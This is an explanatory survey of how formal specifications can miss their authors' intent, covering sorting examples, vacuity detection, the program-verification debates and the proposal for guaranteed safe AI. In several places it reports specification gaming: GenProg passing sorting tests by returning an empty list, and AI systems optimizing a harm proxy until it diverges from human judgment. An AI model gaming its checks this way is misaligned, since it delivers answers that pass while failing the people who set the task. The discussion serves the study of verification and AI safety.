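# Gaps between formal specifications and intended meaning in machine-solved tasks

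## Formal specifications and the ways they can miss what was meant

A formal specification defines what counts as a correct answer to a task, and the assumptions under which the answer must be correct, in a language with exact rules of grammar and meaning. Engineers write specifications for programs, chips and control systems, and mathematicians write them when they state a theorem for a computer to check. One machine can then search for an answer and another can check it against the text of the specification, without human judgment. The intended meaning of the task is the set of answers that the person who posed it would accept if they understood them. When the specification differs from the intended meaning, an answer can pass a check that has no errors and still be useless to that person.

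### A specification for sorting

Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that the output is in ascending order, meaning that for any two positions i < j, the item at i is no larger than the item at j. A routine that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of items that could be out of order. Lecture notes from Northeastern University give another useless function that passes, which keeps only the first item, and the University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* gives a loop that overwrites the array with the numbers 1 to n.

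The empty list has also turned up outside the classroom. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe a case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a system that repairs programs by random variation and selection, on a faulty sorting program. The researchers' tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list. The tests covered particular inputs, but requiring a proof for every input would not have ruled out this repair, because an empty list is in order whatever the input.

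The usual repair is to also require that the output be a permutation (rearrangement) of the input. The textbook definition by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, quoted in *what is a sorting function*, includes this condition. So does the formal definition in *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), where a function f is a sorting algorithm if, for every list l of natural numbers, f(l) is a permutation of l and is sorted.

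"Permutation" then needs its own definition, which can also miss what was meant. For inputs without repeated elements, *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* explains it as a relation in which every element of either list also occurs in the other. Applied to lists with repeats, that test would accept a routine that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. A general definition has to require that each element occur the same number of times in both lists.

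With that settled, the specification excludes all the useless routines above. For plain numbers it also determines the output, because a list of numbers has exactly one ascending rearrangement. For records, more than one output can satisfy it. Suppose a clerk has a list of orders arranged by date and wants it sorted by customer. The clerk probably expects each customer's orders to stay in date order, which is called stability. The postcondition in UT Austin's *specifications for a sorting program* allows items with the same key to come out in either order, so a routine that sorted by customer but shuffled each customer's orders would satisfy it.

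The specification also does not limit running time. A routine could try rearrangements of the list one by one until it finds one in ascending order. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so a routine that tries a billion per second could take up to about 77 years. The specification does not limit memory either, so a routine may make a thousand copies of the list before it starts sorting.

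### What a proof covers

A program's specification usually has two main parts, a precondition that states what must be true of the input before the program starts and a postcondition that states what must be true when it finishes. A common notation is {P} Q {R}, which means that if P is true before program Q runs, then R is true when Q finishes. Binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a list, has the precondition that the list is already sorted. On an unsorted list it may miss an item that is there, but its proof of correctness still holds because the proof covers only sorted lists.

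A proof here is an argument that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. Testing covers only finitely many inputs, as *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) stresses. Long proofs about programs are easy to get wrong on paper, so people write them in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in its language. Tools such as Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, leave much of the proving to an automatic solver.

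Verification means showing that an answer meets its specification, and in this field "correct" means only that the answer does so. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives the example of a function named "inc", for increment, that subtracts one from its input. If the specification requires only that the function turn an integer into an integer, the function is provably correct.

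Every such proof also depends on things that it does not verify but that must be correct for its result to hold. Together these are called the trusted computing base, and the specification is one of them. The proof tools are another, since the prover may have a bug, or someone may have forgotten to replace a placeholder that tells it to accept a statement for now. Computer Things also lists the compiler, the hardware, the operating system, sufficient memory and any unverified library that the verified code calls. It considers prover bugs far rarer than every other way in which verified code goes wrong, although people worry about them a good deal.

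Validation, unlike verification, checks whether the specification expresses what its author meant. Course slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by Barry Boehm, phrase verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI systems.

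No proof assistant can validate a specification by checking that it matches what the person meant. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, and another wants [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that was repeated. Either reading can be formally specified, and a program can provably meet either specification. Only the person who asked can settle which reading is right, so Lahiri considers validation the central bottleneck. Tests, second opinions and automatic metrics can serve only as proxies for that person's judgment.

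### Allowed answers and acceptable answers

Let S be the set of answers that the specification allows, and I the set of answers that the person would accept. Verification shows that an answer is in S, but the person wants an answer in I. The specification is weak if S contains answers that are not in I, and over-strong if I contains answers that are not in S. An over-strong specification may even leave S empty. The specification matches the intended meaning exactly only when S = I.

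Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, define a correct formalization by the same comparison and add that only the user knows the intended set. Their sets consist of input-output pairs, so the 77-year sorting routine is indistinguishable from a fast one that returns the same lists. The two routines can be distinguished if the members of S and I are whole answers, such as a program with its speed and memory use.

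Researchers describe the two inclusions with the words "sound" and "complete", but use them in opposite ways. Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits only intended behavior. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid implementation, which Dai and colleagues would call complete. *SpecRL* (2026) defines both words by comparison with an existing program, without reference to intent. The terms "weak" and "over-strong" avoid this confusion.

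An over-strong specification blocks good answers, and its author tends to notice because proofs fail or no program seems to work. A weak specification produces no such signal, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a bad answer. A programmer who has to meet "the output is in ascending order" will almost certainly write a real sorting routine, because programmers know what sorting is for, whereas GenProg's search had only the tests to go by, and the empty list was easier to reach than a repair. The harm from a weak specification therefore depends on who or what picks the answer from S.

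### Four failures

A weak specification, in the running example, looks like this:

```
Specification:  the output is in ascending order.
Allowed:        [3, 1, 2] becomes [ ].
```

Experts can overlook the same gap. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a routine returning the elements common to two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it, because nothing requires a common element to be in the result. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first requirement closes the gap.

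Specifications are sometimes weak by choice. The Computer Things article discusses verified versions of leftpad, a small function that pads a string to a given width. The proofs concern the string's length as the programming language counts it, but some users care about its width on the screen, which differs for certain Unicode characters. A proof about screen width would have to deal with the core Unicode standard, which is 1,243 pages long, and would need a formula for what readers perceive as aligned, which may depend on the font.

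An over-strong specification can come from a single symbol, here "smaller than" in place of "no larger than":

```
Specification:  the output rearranges the input, each item smaller than the next.
Forbidden:      [2, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 2].
```

This works on lists without repeats, so a few casual tests would not expose the problem. But no output qualifies for [2, 1, 2], and since a sorting routine has to handle every list, no routine meets the specification.

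A specification can be both too weak and too strong, allowing wrong behavior while forbidding right behavior. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, describe how this can happen when a language model writes a specification after seeing a faulty program. The model may copy the program's mistake into the specification, so the faulty program passes verification. Wang and colleagues call such specifications "misled" and conclude that successful verification does not always mean the program is correct.

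Vacuous satisfaction means meeting a specification for a trivial reason, such as a condition that never arises:

```
Specification:  if i < j and j < i, the item at i is no larger than the item at j.
Allowed:        [3, 1, 2] becomes [3, 1, 2].
```

No two positions satisfy both inequalities, so the requirement never applies and every output passes. In terms of the two sets, this is an extreme kind of weakness. It merits a separate name because the formula looks like a real requirement, and because the defect is often visible in the formula itself, without any knowledge of I. The notation {P} Q {R} also allows a vacuous case. It requires R only if the program finishes, so a sorting routine that runs forever meets any postcondition. Proofs of total correctness must also show that the program finishes.

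A condition can also constrain the result on some inputs but not on others. *DSpec2Test* (2026), on generating tests from Dafny specifications, gives the example of a routine that finds the last occurrence of a value in a sorted list. The solver picks the smallest possible test, a list with one element. Two of the conditions then hold trivially, and a faulty routine that takes the first element passes. The conditions are no longer trivial when the test searches for 5 in a list such as [5, 5, 6].

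The remaining failure lies in the model, the simplified description of a program, device or environment about which a proof is made. A model may leave out something that matters:

```
Model:    1,500,000,000 + 1,500,000,001 =  3,000,000,001
Machine:  1,500,000,000 + 1,500,000,001 = -1,294,967,295
```

Binary search finds the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum, and merge sort, a standard sorting method, splits its list the same way. With unlimited integers, the result always lies between the ends. But many machines store integers in 32 bits, where a sum above 2,147,483,647 can wrap around to a negative number, and the program then looks for an item at a position that does not exist. Computer Things cites informal proofs of binary search that made this mistake. The specification may have been just what everyone wanted, and the program meets it with unlimited integers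 but can fail to meet it with 32-bit ones.

### Why the question matters for AI

People routinely state goals loosely and rely on shared context to fill the gaps. AI systems typically lack that context, according to *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026), and some proposals for safe AI would withhold it on purpose. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) discusses "STEM AI", a system confined to science, engineering and mathematics that never models humans and would therefore be less able to deceive them. Such confinement also makes specifications easier to write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls them routine in the design of automatic controllers and often achievable for domain-specific AI, whereas a rule that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice would need a very detailed model of the world.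 But the confined system lacks the knowledge needed to correct a faulty specification. A programmer told only that "the output is in ascending order" knows why people sort things, and so returns the sorted input without noticing that an empty list would also meet the specification. A system that receives tasks only in formal language, and knows nothing of the people who set them, has no reason to prefer the sorted list, so the specification has to be repaired before the system receives it.

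### What would have to be counted

Formal methods remove one class of error, the answer that fails its own specification. Their effect on other errors is less clear. Errors might largely disappear, because writing a specification forces people to think the task through. Some might remain in the specification, but fewer than the proof eliminated. Or about as many might turn up in the specification and its assumptions as used to turn up in the answers. Dai and colleagues take the last view of specifications that language models write, which they think only relocate the problem of trust.

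Telling these outcomes apart requires counting errors in answers, and errors in specifications and assumptions, for similar tasks done with and without formal methods. Someone who knows the intended meaning has to judge each case, because comparing an answer with the formal text cannot reveal a fault in that text. The counts also need a common rule for classifying errors. Computer Things classifies the binary search bug as a wrong property but concedes that it could equally be a wrong assumption. An ambiguity already in the spoken request, like the one about duplicates, should not count as an error that formalization introduced. The effort spent looking for errors also has to be comparable, because a specification that nobody has reread since its proof succeeded will have few known errors whatever its quality.

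## Theoretical arguments on whether a specification can be shown to be right

A proof of correctness relates a program to its specification, and both are formal texts. The intended meaning of the task is not a formal text, so such a proof cannot relate the specification to it. An engineer who doubts a specification can write a more detailed one and prove that the first follows from it, but must then ask whether the second expresses the intended meaning. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) took as their motto a question that the logician J. Barkley Rosser put to anyone offering a precise definition of an intuitive idea, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?"

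The evidence that a specification is right always includes some human judgment, though this does not mean that specifications are usually wrong. Critics and defenders of program verification have argued since the 1970s about how good that evidence can be.

### Three objections to program verification

De Millo and colleagues mainly argued that the verification of a program would convince no one. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, restate it, generalize it and use it, but a program's verification is long and shallow, and nobody wants to read it. De Millo and colleagues discussed the gap between intention and specification more briefly. They thought it self-evident that a person has to take an informal step somewhere between a requirement, which starts out informal, and a program, which is formal. They would not have rejected verification for that reason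 alone. Forty years later, in *A Polemical Overreach*, Lipton (2019) had mixed feelings about the paper but still asked who proves that the specification is correct.

The argument about belief has held up less well. In 1979 nobody had verified a working system, and De Millo and colleagues predicted that no verifier would ever accept a real one. Engineers have since verified seL4, the kernel (core) of an operating system. A proof assistant can check such a proof however tedious it is, which leaves people to read the specification. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), that De Millo and colleagues' paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions from them.

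*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) focuses on this gap. Speaking at a symposium on accidental nuclear war, Smith began with a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. Smith saw no reason to think that a formal specification and a proof would have revealed the problem.

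A proof shows that a program and a specification are compatible, so Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". One of Smith's examples is a program that factors a number C, where the specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the person who wrote the specification expects 2 and 7, but a provably correct program may return 1 and 14. Adding the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 still allows −1 and −14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 would exclude that answer too, but would make the specification too strong instead of too weak, because a prime such as 13 would have no valid answer.

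Smith also pointed out that programmers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model, and that nothing in verification compares the model with the world. Some traffic lights, for example, detect cars by their metal and fail to detect bicycles. Better wording cannot fix this problem. Simulation does not help either, because a simulation runs on the same kind of model.

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove theorems about algorithms, which are logical structures. But he held that a program running on a computer is part of a chain of physical causes, so people can know how it will behave only with the uncertainty of all empirical knowledge. On this view, no proof could completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

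Of these arguments, only Smith's objection and the informal step described by De Millo and colleagues concern whether a specification is right. The warning system in Smith's example would still report the moon as an attack if every chip worked perfectly. Fetzer's objection concerns the physical machine, since a chip can overheat even when the specification is perfect.

### Replies to Fetzer

Fetzer's article drew a large and angry response. The letter *Editorial Process Verification* denied that verification had ever aimed at an absolute guarantee. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treated verification as applied mathematics. He argued that a theorem about a model of a computer is informative about the real computer to the extent that the model fits, and that such models fit rather well because people built the machines and know how they work. Barwise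 also cited a reply by John Dobson and Brian Randell, who held that a proof rules out only certain kinds of error. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) offered a refutation, a few lines long, of the claim that program verification is impossible. If a program's specification is logically equivalent to "true", a single step of logic proves that the program meets it. But every program meets such a specification, so the example does not answer Smith.

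Barwise agreed with much of Smith's argument. A proof of program correctness shows that the program carries out a given algorithm. For the whole computer system to be correct, that algorithm must also do its job in the real world, and checking this requires a model of the surroundings and the users. Barwise thought that modeling a user's beliefs, desires and skill with a mouse would be much harder than modeling the solar system. He attributed many bugs in widely used programs to situations that the designers did not anticipate.

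### Brevity and independent authors

Defenders of verification can accept that no proof shows a specification is right and still expect people to get specifications right more often than programs. One reason is that specifications are shorter, because they describe a result without explaining how to obtain it. Smith's example is a dairy that wants to make one delivery to each store over the shortest total distance. The specification takes one sentence, but the program has to spell out how to find the route. A short text has fewer places for a mistake, and a reviewer can consider all of it at once.

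De Millo and colleagues thought this was true of textbook algorithms but not of working systems, whose specifications are often about as long as the systems themselves. They cited the payroll of the French National Railroad, which used more than 3,000 pay rates. Such rules make up much of a payroll program, and its specification must include them. Smith likewise considered specifications as prone to bugs as programs.

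A specification may also be short because something is missing. Smith imagines a company ordering refrigerators with an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, a power limit of 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic meter. A cold plastic bag might meet these conditions, as might a machine that flings projectiles when its door opens. The temperature condition is also too strict, because a good refrigerator violates it when someone unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside. Shortening a specification reduces wrong statements but can leave out necessary conditions. Brevity works best as a reply to Smith for tasks like sorting numbers, where two short conditions determine the output.

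Another safeguard is to have two people write specifications separately and then try to prove the specifications equivalent. If they differ, a tool may find an input for which they give different results, and the client can decide what the result should be in that case. Even a client who cannot read a formula can say what a particular list should look like after its duplicates are removed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using AI systems to generate such cases.

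Without a client to ask, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which side is. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group obtained the American result.

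Agreement between two specifications is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that they may not be independent. De Millo and colleagues argued that checking a program against its specification has value only if people derived the two independently, which stops being true once engineers revise each in light of the other. The same condition applies to comparing two specifications, and people who write them without ever speaking to each other may still share a misunderstanding because they read the same ambiguous request or learned the same textbook definition.

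Suppose, for illustration, that each author gets 10% of the points in a specification wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the points. Suppose instead that 4% of the points mislead everyone and each author errs independently on 6.25% of the rest, so that each still gets 10% wrong. Both are then wrong on about 4.4% of the points, and adding a third author lowers the share that all get wrong only to about 4.0%. An equivalence proof is therefore good at catching individual slips, but finding a shared misunderstanding takes someone who knows something the authors don't, such as the client or a user.

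### Derived consequences and reuse

People can also derive consequences from a specification and compare them with what they expect. For example, they would expect a sorted list to be as long as the original. This does not follow from "the output is in ascending order", because an empty list also satisfies that condition. The failure to derive the expected property shows that the specification is too weak.

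A successful derivation is weaker evidence. Smith's second factoring specification requires that A × B = C and that neither factor equals 1. If all the numbers are whole and C is positive, its author, having seen the answer 1 and 14, might check that neither factor can equal C, and then that both factors are smaller than C. Both properties follow from the specification, the second because negative numbers are smaller than positive ones. The answer −1 and −14 therefore passes both checks. It would fail a check that both factors are positive, but an author who forgot about negative numbers while writing the specification may forget about them again while testing it.

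Contradictory specifications pass every check of this kind, because any statement follows from a contradiction. The author therefore also needs evidence that some answer satisfies the specification. Comparing a consequence with an expectation takes human judgment, so Rosser's question still applies, but the method replaces one difficult judgment about a whole formula with several easier ones. Similarly, according to Paulson, the developers of seL4 still test verified code to confirm expectations, for instance that the kernel's interface is the one they intended.

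Proving that one program meets a specification, and then using that specification to verify another program, can expose errors in the specification that nobody thought to look for. Suppose a billing program sorts a company's orders by customer and then has to send an invoice for every order. Its proof uses the sorting routine's postcondition as a premise. If that postcondition is only "the output is in ascending order", the proof fails, because orders could have disappeared during sorting. An over-strong postcondition makes the billing proof easier, but makes it harder to prove that the sorting routine meets the postcondition.

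*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a test of this kind for machine translations of mathematics. A formal statement would count as a correct translation if it has a proof and helps prove other statements the way its informal counterpart does. De Millo and colleagues describe a similar process among mathematicians, who trust a theorem more when they use it without running into contradictions. This process can be slow. Mathematicians reformulated Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid, for almost two hundred years before it reached a stable form.

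Reuse tests only the parts of a specification that later proofs need. It is also a better test of a sorting routine, which thousands of programs may call, than of one railroad's payroll. It helps least with the outermost requirement of a system, such as "raise the alarm when missiles approach", which is the closest to the intended meaning. Officers rely on this requirement, rather than other programs, so it is usually not a premise of any further proof.

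### An illustrative model of faults

A small model shows when formalization reduces the number of faults. Let a program have N lines and its specification S lines, with q faults per line in both. Before formalization the specification is informal, and review catches a share r of the faults in both texts. Afterwards the specification is formal, review catches a share f of its faults, and a proof removes every fault in the program. The expected number of remaining faults is:

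```
Before:  q × (1 − r) × (N + S)
After:   q × (1 − f) × S
```

Suppose, for illustration, that the program has 10,000 lines, with one fault per 100 lines, and that review catches 80% of faults in ordinary texts but only 50% in formal specifications, which are harder to read.

| Specification | Stage | Faults in program | Faults in specification | Total | Share in specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
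| 1,000 lines | Before | 20 | 2 | 22 | 9% |
| 1,000 lines | After | 0 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10,000 lines | Before | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 10,000 lines | After | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

With the short specification, the total falls from 22 to 5, even though the specification contains more faults than before. With a specification as long as the program, the total rises from 40 to 50. At these review rates, formalization lowers the total if the specification is shorter than two-thirds of the program, so its value depends heavily on whether De Millo and colleagues were right about the length of real specifications.

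Review matters as much as length. If people caught faults equally well in formal and informal texts, the total number of faults would fall for a specification of any length. If second authors, derived consequences and reuse raised the share caught in formal specifications to 90%, the short specification would keep only one fault, fewer than in its informal version. In Barwise's experience, however, errors often enter when someone translates an English description into formal notation, and Barwise preferred to describe algorithms in the ordinary language of mathematicians.

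The last column is 100% after formalization in both cases because the proof has removed all other faults. All remaining faults can therefore be in the specification whether formalization brought a large improvement or made things worse.

The model handles omissions badly. Deleting 500 lines of requirements from the short specification would halve its predicted faults, from 5 to 2.5, although each missing requirement might be a fault. The model also leaves out faults in the compiler and the hardware, and it counts all faults as equally harmful. De Millo and colleagues feared that faults in verified systems would do more harm, because people remove safeguards from a system they believe cannot fail. They quoted the designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, who had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

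### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers of safety-critical AI systems provide quantitative safety guarantees. In such a guarantee, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The specification therefore covers effects in the world, the area where Smith thought verification had least to offer.

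The paper ranks ways of obtaining a safety specification from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Level 3 covers handwritten specifications for limited properties, level 5 covers specifications that AI systems assemble from parts that people have checked, and level 7 is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context. One of the easier tasks the paper lists is building a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification for this task could be a list of forbidden sequences, which experts could review, but the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

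A general ban on harm is much harder to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that "harm" is vague because people disagree about whether borderline cases count, so a specification has no agreed set of acceptable answers to match in those cases. Smith raised a related difficulty in 1985. In his example, the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defense, and after several more steps a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. Smith asked whose intention the program should satisfy. Adding a second author or deriving consequences from the specification can reveal such a disagreement but cannot resolve it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, and argues that an explicit specification at least gives regulators and the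 public something to examine and challenge.

Developers could replace harm with something easier to measure, but according to the paper, such a proxy may match people's judgment in normal situations and diverge from that judgment once an AI system optimizes for the proxy. Optimization also limits how reassuring a low fault count can be, because a powerful search may find the one remaining weak clause, as GenProg found the empty list.

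Critics have focused on the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, sufficiently accurate models and data would be hard to get. Dickson is therefore extremely skeptical that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world accurately enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive written or recorded critiques.

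The position paper anticipated part of this. It argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But this bound falls quickly as n grows. With ε at 0.1%, it is about 37% for 1,000 steps.

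Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem moves, but in the fault model above, moving it reduced 22 faults to 5 when the specification was short. The DNA synthesizer resembles that case, and Dickson's doubts about major threats don't rule out narrow guarantees of this kind. But nobody has a short specification of harm in general whose consequences people would agree on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also considers deliberately over-strong conditions, which would be sufficient for safety without defining harm exactly. One is that the AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. This would prevent a great deal of harm, but it would also prevent much of what people want such systems to do.

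## Automatic checks for specifications that hold for trivial reasons

Although a computer cannot check that a specification expresses what its author meant, it can detect many specifications that hold for a reason the author would consider trivial. Most methods for doing this come from model checking, which engineers use to verify chips, communication protocols and controllers. A model checker takes a model of a design, usually a finite set of states and the possible steps between them, and a property that every run of the design should have. It then searches through everything the design can do. If the property fails on some run, the tool outputs that run as a counterexample, which may show an engineer that the design is fine and the property is wrong. If the property holds, the tool outputs only "true", which gives the engineer nothing to examine. Simmonds, Davies and colleagues (2007),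 in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, list "sanity checks" for such an answer, which look for errors in the model, its environment or the property.

### Requests and acknowledgments

Engineers usually write these properties in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "not" and "if". G p means that p holds now and at every later step, and F p means that p holds now or at some later step. Combining them, GF p means that p holds infinitely often. The requirement "every request is eventually acknowledged" becomes:

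```
G(request → F acknowledge)
```

Suppose an engineer checks this property on a memory controller, but the model of the surrounding chip has the request wire stuck at zero. No request can occur, so the property would hold even if the controller had no circuit for acknowledgments.

This is vacuous satisfaction, which has a precise definition in model checking. A property holds vacuously in a design if it holds there but has a subformula (a part of the formula) that does not affect the result, meaning the property would still hold whatever replaced that subformula. With the stuck wire, any other condition could replace "acknowledge" and the model checker would still output "true".

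Trying every possible replacement would take forever. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed that one replacement is enough for each occurrence of a subformula:

1. Check the original property, and continue only if it holds.
2. Count the negations around the occurrence, treating the "if" side of an implication as one negation. The occurrence is positive if the number is even and negative if it is odd.
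3. Replace a positive occurrence by "false", or a negative one by "true".
4. Check the new property. If it also holds, the original holds vacuously with respect to that occurrence.

The replacement in step 3 produces the most demanding version of the property that any replacement could, so a design that satisfies it satisfies all the others. Only the smallest parts of a formula need checking, because if a larger part does not affect the result, neither does anything inside it. A formula that mentions two signals once each therefore needs two additional runs of the model checker.

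In the example, "acknowledge" is positive. Replacing it by "false" gives G(request → F false), and since "false" never holds, this simplifies to G(not request), or "no request ever occurs". "Request" is negative, and replacing it by "true" gives GF acknowledge, or "acknowledgments occur infinitely often". The results depend on the design:

| Design | Original property | G(not request) | GF acknowledge | Verdict |
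|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request wire stuck at zero, no acknowledgments | holds | holds | fails | vacuous in "acknowledge" |
| Requests possible, acknowledgment at every step | holds | fails | holds | vacuous in "request" |
| Requests possible, one acknowledgment after each | holds | fails | fails | not vacuous |

When a strengthened property fails, the model checker outputs a counterexample, which is an interesting witness for the original property. The counterexample to G(not request) is a run in which a request occurs and, because the original property holds, an acknowledgment follows. The counterexample to GF acknowledge is a run in which both requests and acknowledgments stop. The engineer can compare these two runs with what the controller should do.

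The check would also have exposed GenProg's repair of the sorting program, which always returned an empty list. The specification required the output to be in ascending order. Replacing the comparison between items with "false" turns this into a requirement that the output have fewer than two items. The repaired program still meets this requirement, but a real sorting routine violates it on any list of two or more items.

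Replacing one occurrence of a signal at a time can miss a trivial property if the signal appears more than once. For example, G(p → p) holds in every design, whatever p means. Replacing the p on the right with "false" gives G(not p), and replacing the p on the left with "true" gives G p. Both fail if p is sometimes true and sometimes false, so the procedure reports nothing wrong. Replacing both occurrences with the same arbitrary signal would reveal the problem. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) discusses several competing definitions of vacuity. *Timed Vacuity* extends the idea to time limits, such as a requirement that an acknowledgment follow within a fixed interval, where the limit may not affect the result. It also notes that most industrial model-checking tools now include vacuity detection.

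### The figures from IBM

Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh developed an early method for detecting vacuous results at IBM in the 1990s. They reported that typically about 20% of properties held vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these results always pointed to a real problem in the design, its environment or the property.

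The figure summarizes one company's experience with hardware and is not a count over a defined sample. It does not measure how often specifications are wrong, because a mistake in the environment model, such as the stuck wire, can make a correct property vacuous. It covers first runs, before the engineers made any repairs, and excludes properties that were wrong in less trivial ways. Still, it shows that experienced engineers often obtained proofs that established almost nothing, and that an automatic check that took little computation revealed this.

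Later authors were more cautious about the word "always". Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, write only that vacuous properties "often signal problems". Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite studies in which the people verifying a system did not consider every vacuity a problem. Shoham Ben-David co-wrote both this paper and the IBM report.

The two statements may differ because they concern different checks. The IBM method covered a restricted set of properties, while Kupferman and Vardi's covers many more formulas and examines them in finer detail. Purandare and Somenzi point out that Kupferman and Vardi did not address how useful this finer examination was in practice. The second design in the table above shows why finer examination can raise false alarms. A controller that acknowledges at every step may be a mistake. A traffic light that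 turns green for each road in turn, whether or not a car is waiting, has the same logical form but may be working as intended. Ben-David and colleagues concentrate on temporal antecedent failure, in which the condition that should trigger a requirement never arises. A stuck request wire causes this kind of failure, and hardly anyone would want it.

### Contradictory assumptions

Program verifiers and proof assistants have a similar weakness. The statement {P} Q {R} is true for every program Q and every postcondition R if no input can meet the precondition P. Suppose a specification for binary search requires the list to be in ascending order and its first item to be larger than its last. No such list exists, so a verifier will accept a proof that the search always returns position 7.

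An engineer can test whether a specification holds trivially by asking the verifier to prove the postcondition "false". If the proof succeeds, either no input meets the precondition or the program never finishes on any input that does. The same test can expose contradictory assumptions about a library that the program calls, which would make every proof that relies on them worthless. But a failed proof attempt does not show that the assumptions are consistent, because the prover may have stopped before finding a proof. An example input that meets all the assumptions does show that they are consistent, but the specification may still cover very few cases. For example, a precondition for binary search that only one-item lists can meet would leave almost all of the algorithm's behavior unverified.

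Theorem statements can also contain inconsistent hypotheses. Any theorem about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true, whatever it concludes, because no such number exists. One can check for this by trying to prove "false" from the hypotheses or by looking for an object that satisfies them. Here too, finding an inconsistency does not always mean there is an error. The standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational uses the fact that if a and b are positive whole numbers with a² = 2b², then a is even. The proof aims to show that no such numbers exist, so this step is vacuous but necessary. The check is therefore more informative for a project's final theorem than for the lemmas leading to it, and it applies equally to statements written by language models.

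### Changing the design instead of the property

Vacuity detection changes the property and keeps the design fixed, while mutation coverage does the reverse. A tool makes a small change to the design (a mutation), such as inverting a signal or deleting a line of code, then checks all the properties again. If they still hold, no property depends on the part that changed, and the specification may lack a requirement.

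Mutating the program can reveal weak specifications that a vacuity check misses. The loop from the University of Washington slide, which overwrites an array with the numbers 1 to n, satisfies "the output is in ascending order". It does so non-vacuously, since an output of two or more items has pairs to compare. If a mutation makes the loop write 2 to n + 1 instead, the specification still holds, so it places no condition on which numbers the output contains. Mutations also expose the gap when the original program is correct. If a mutation makes a correct sorting routine drop its last item, the routine still returns a list in ascending order, which points to the missing requirement that the output be a permutation of the input.

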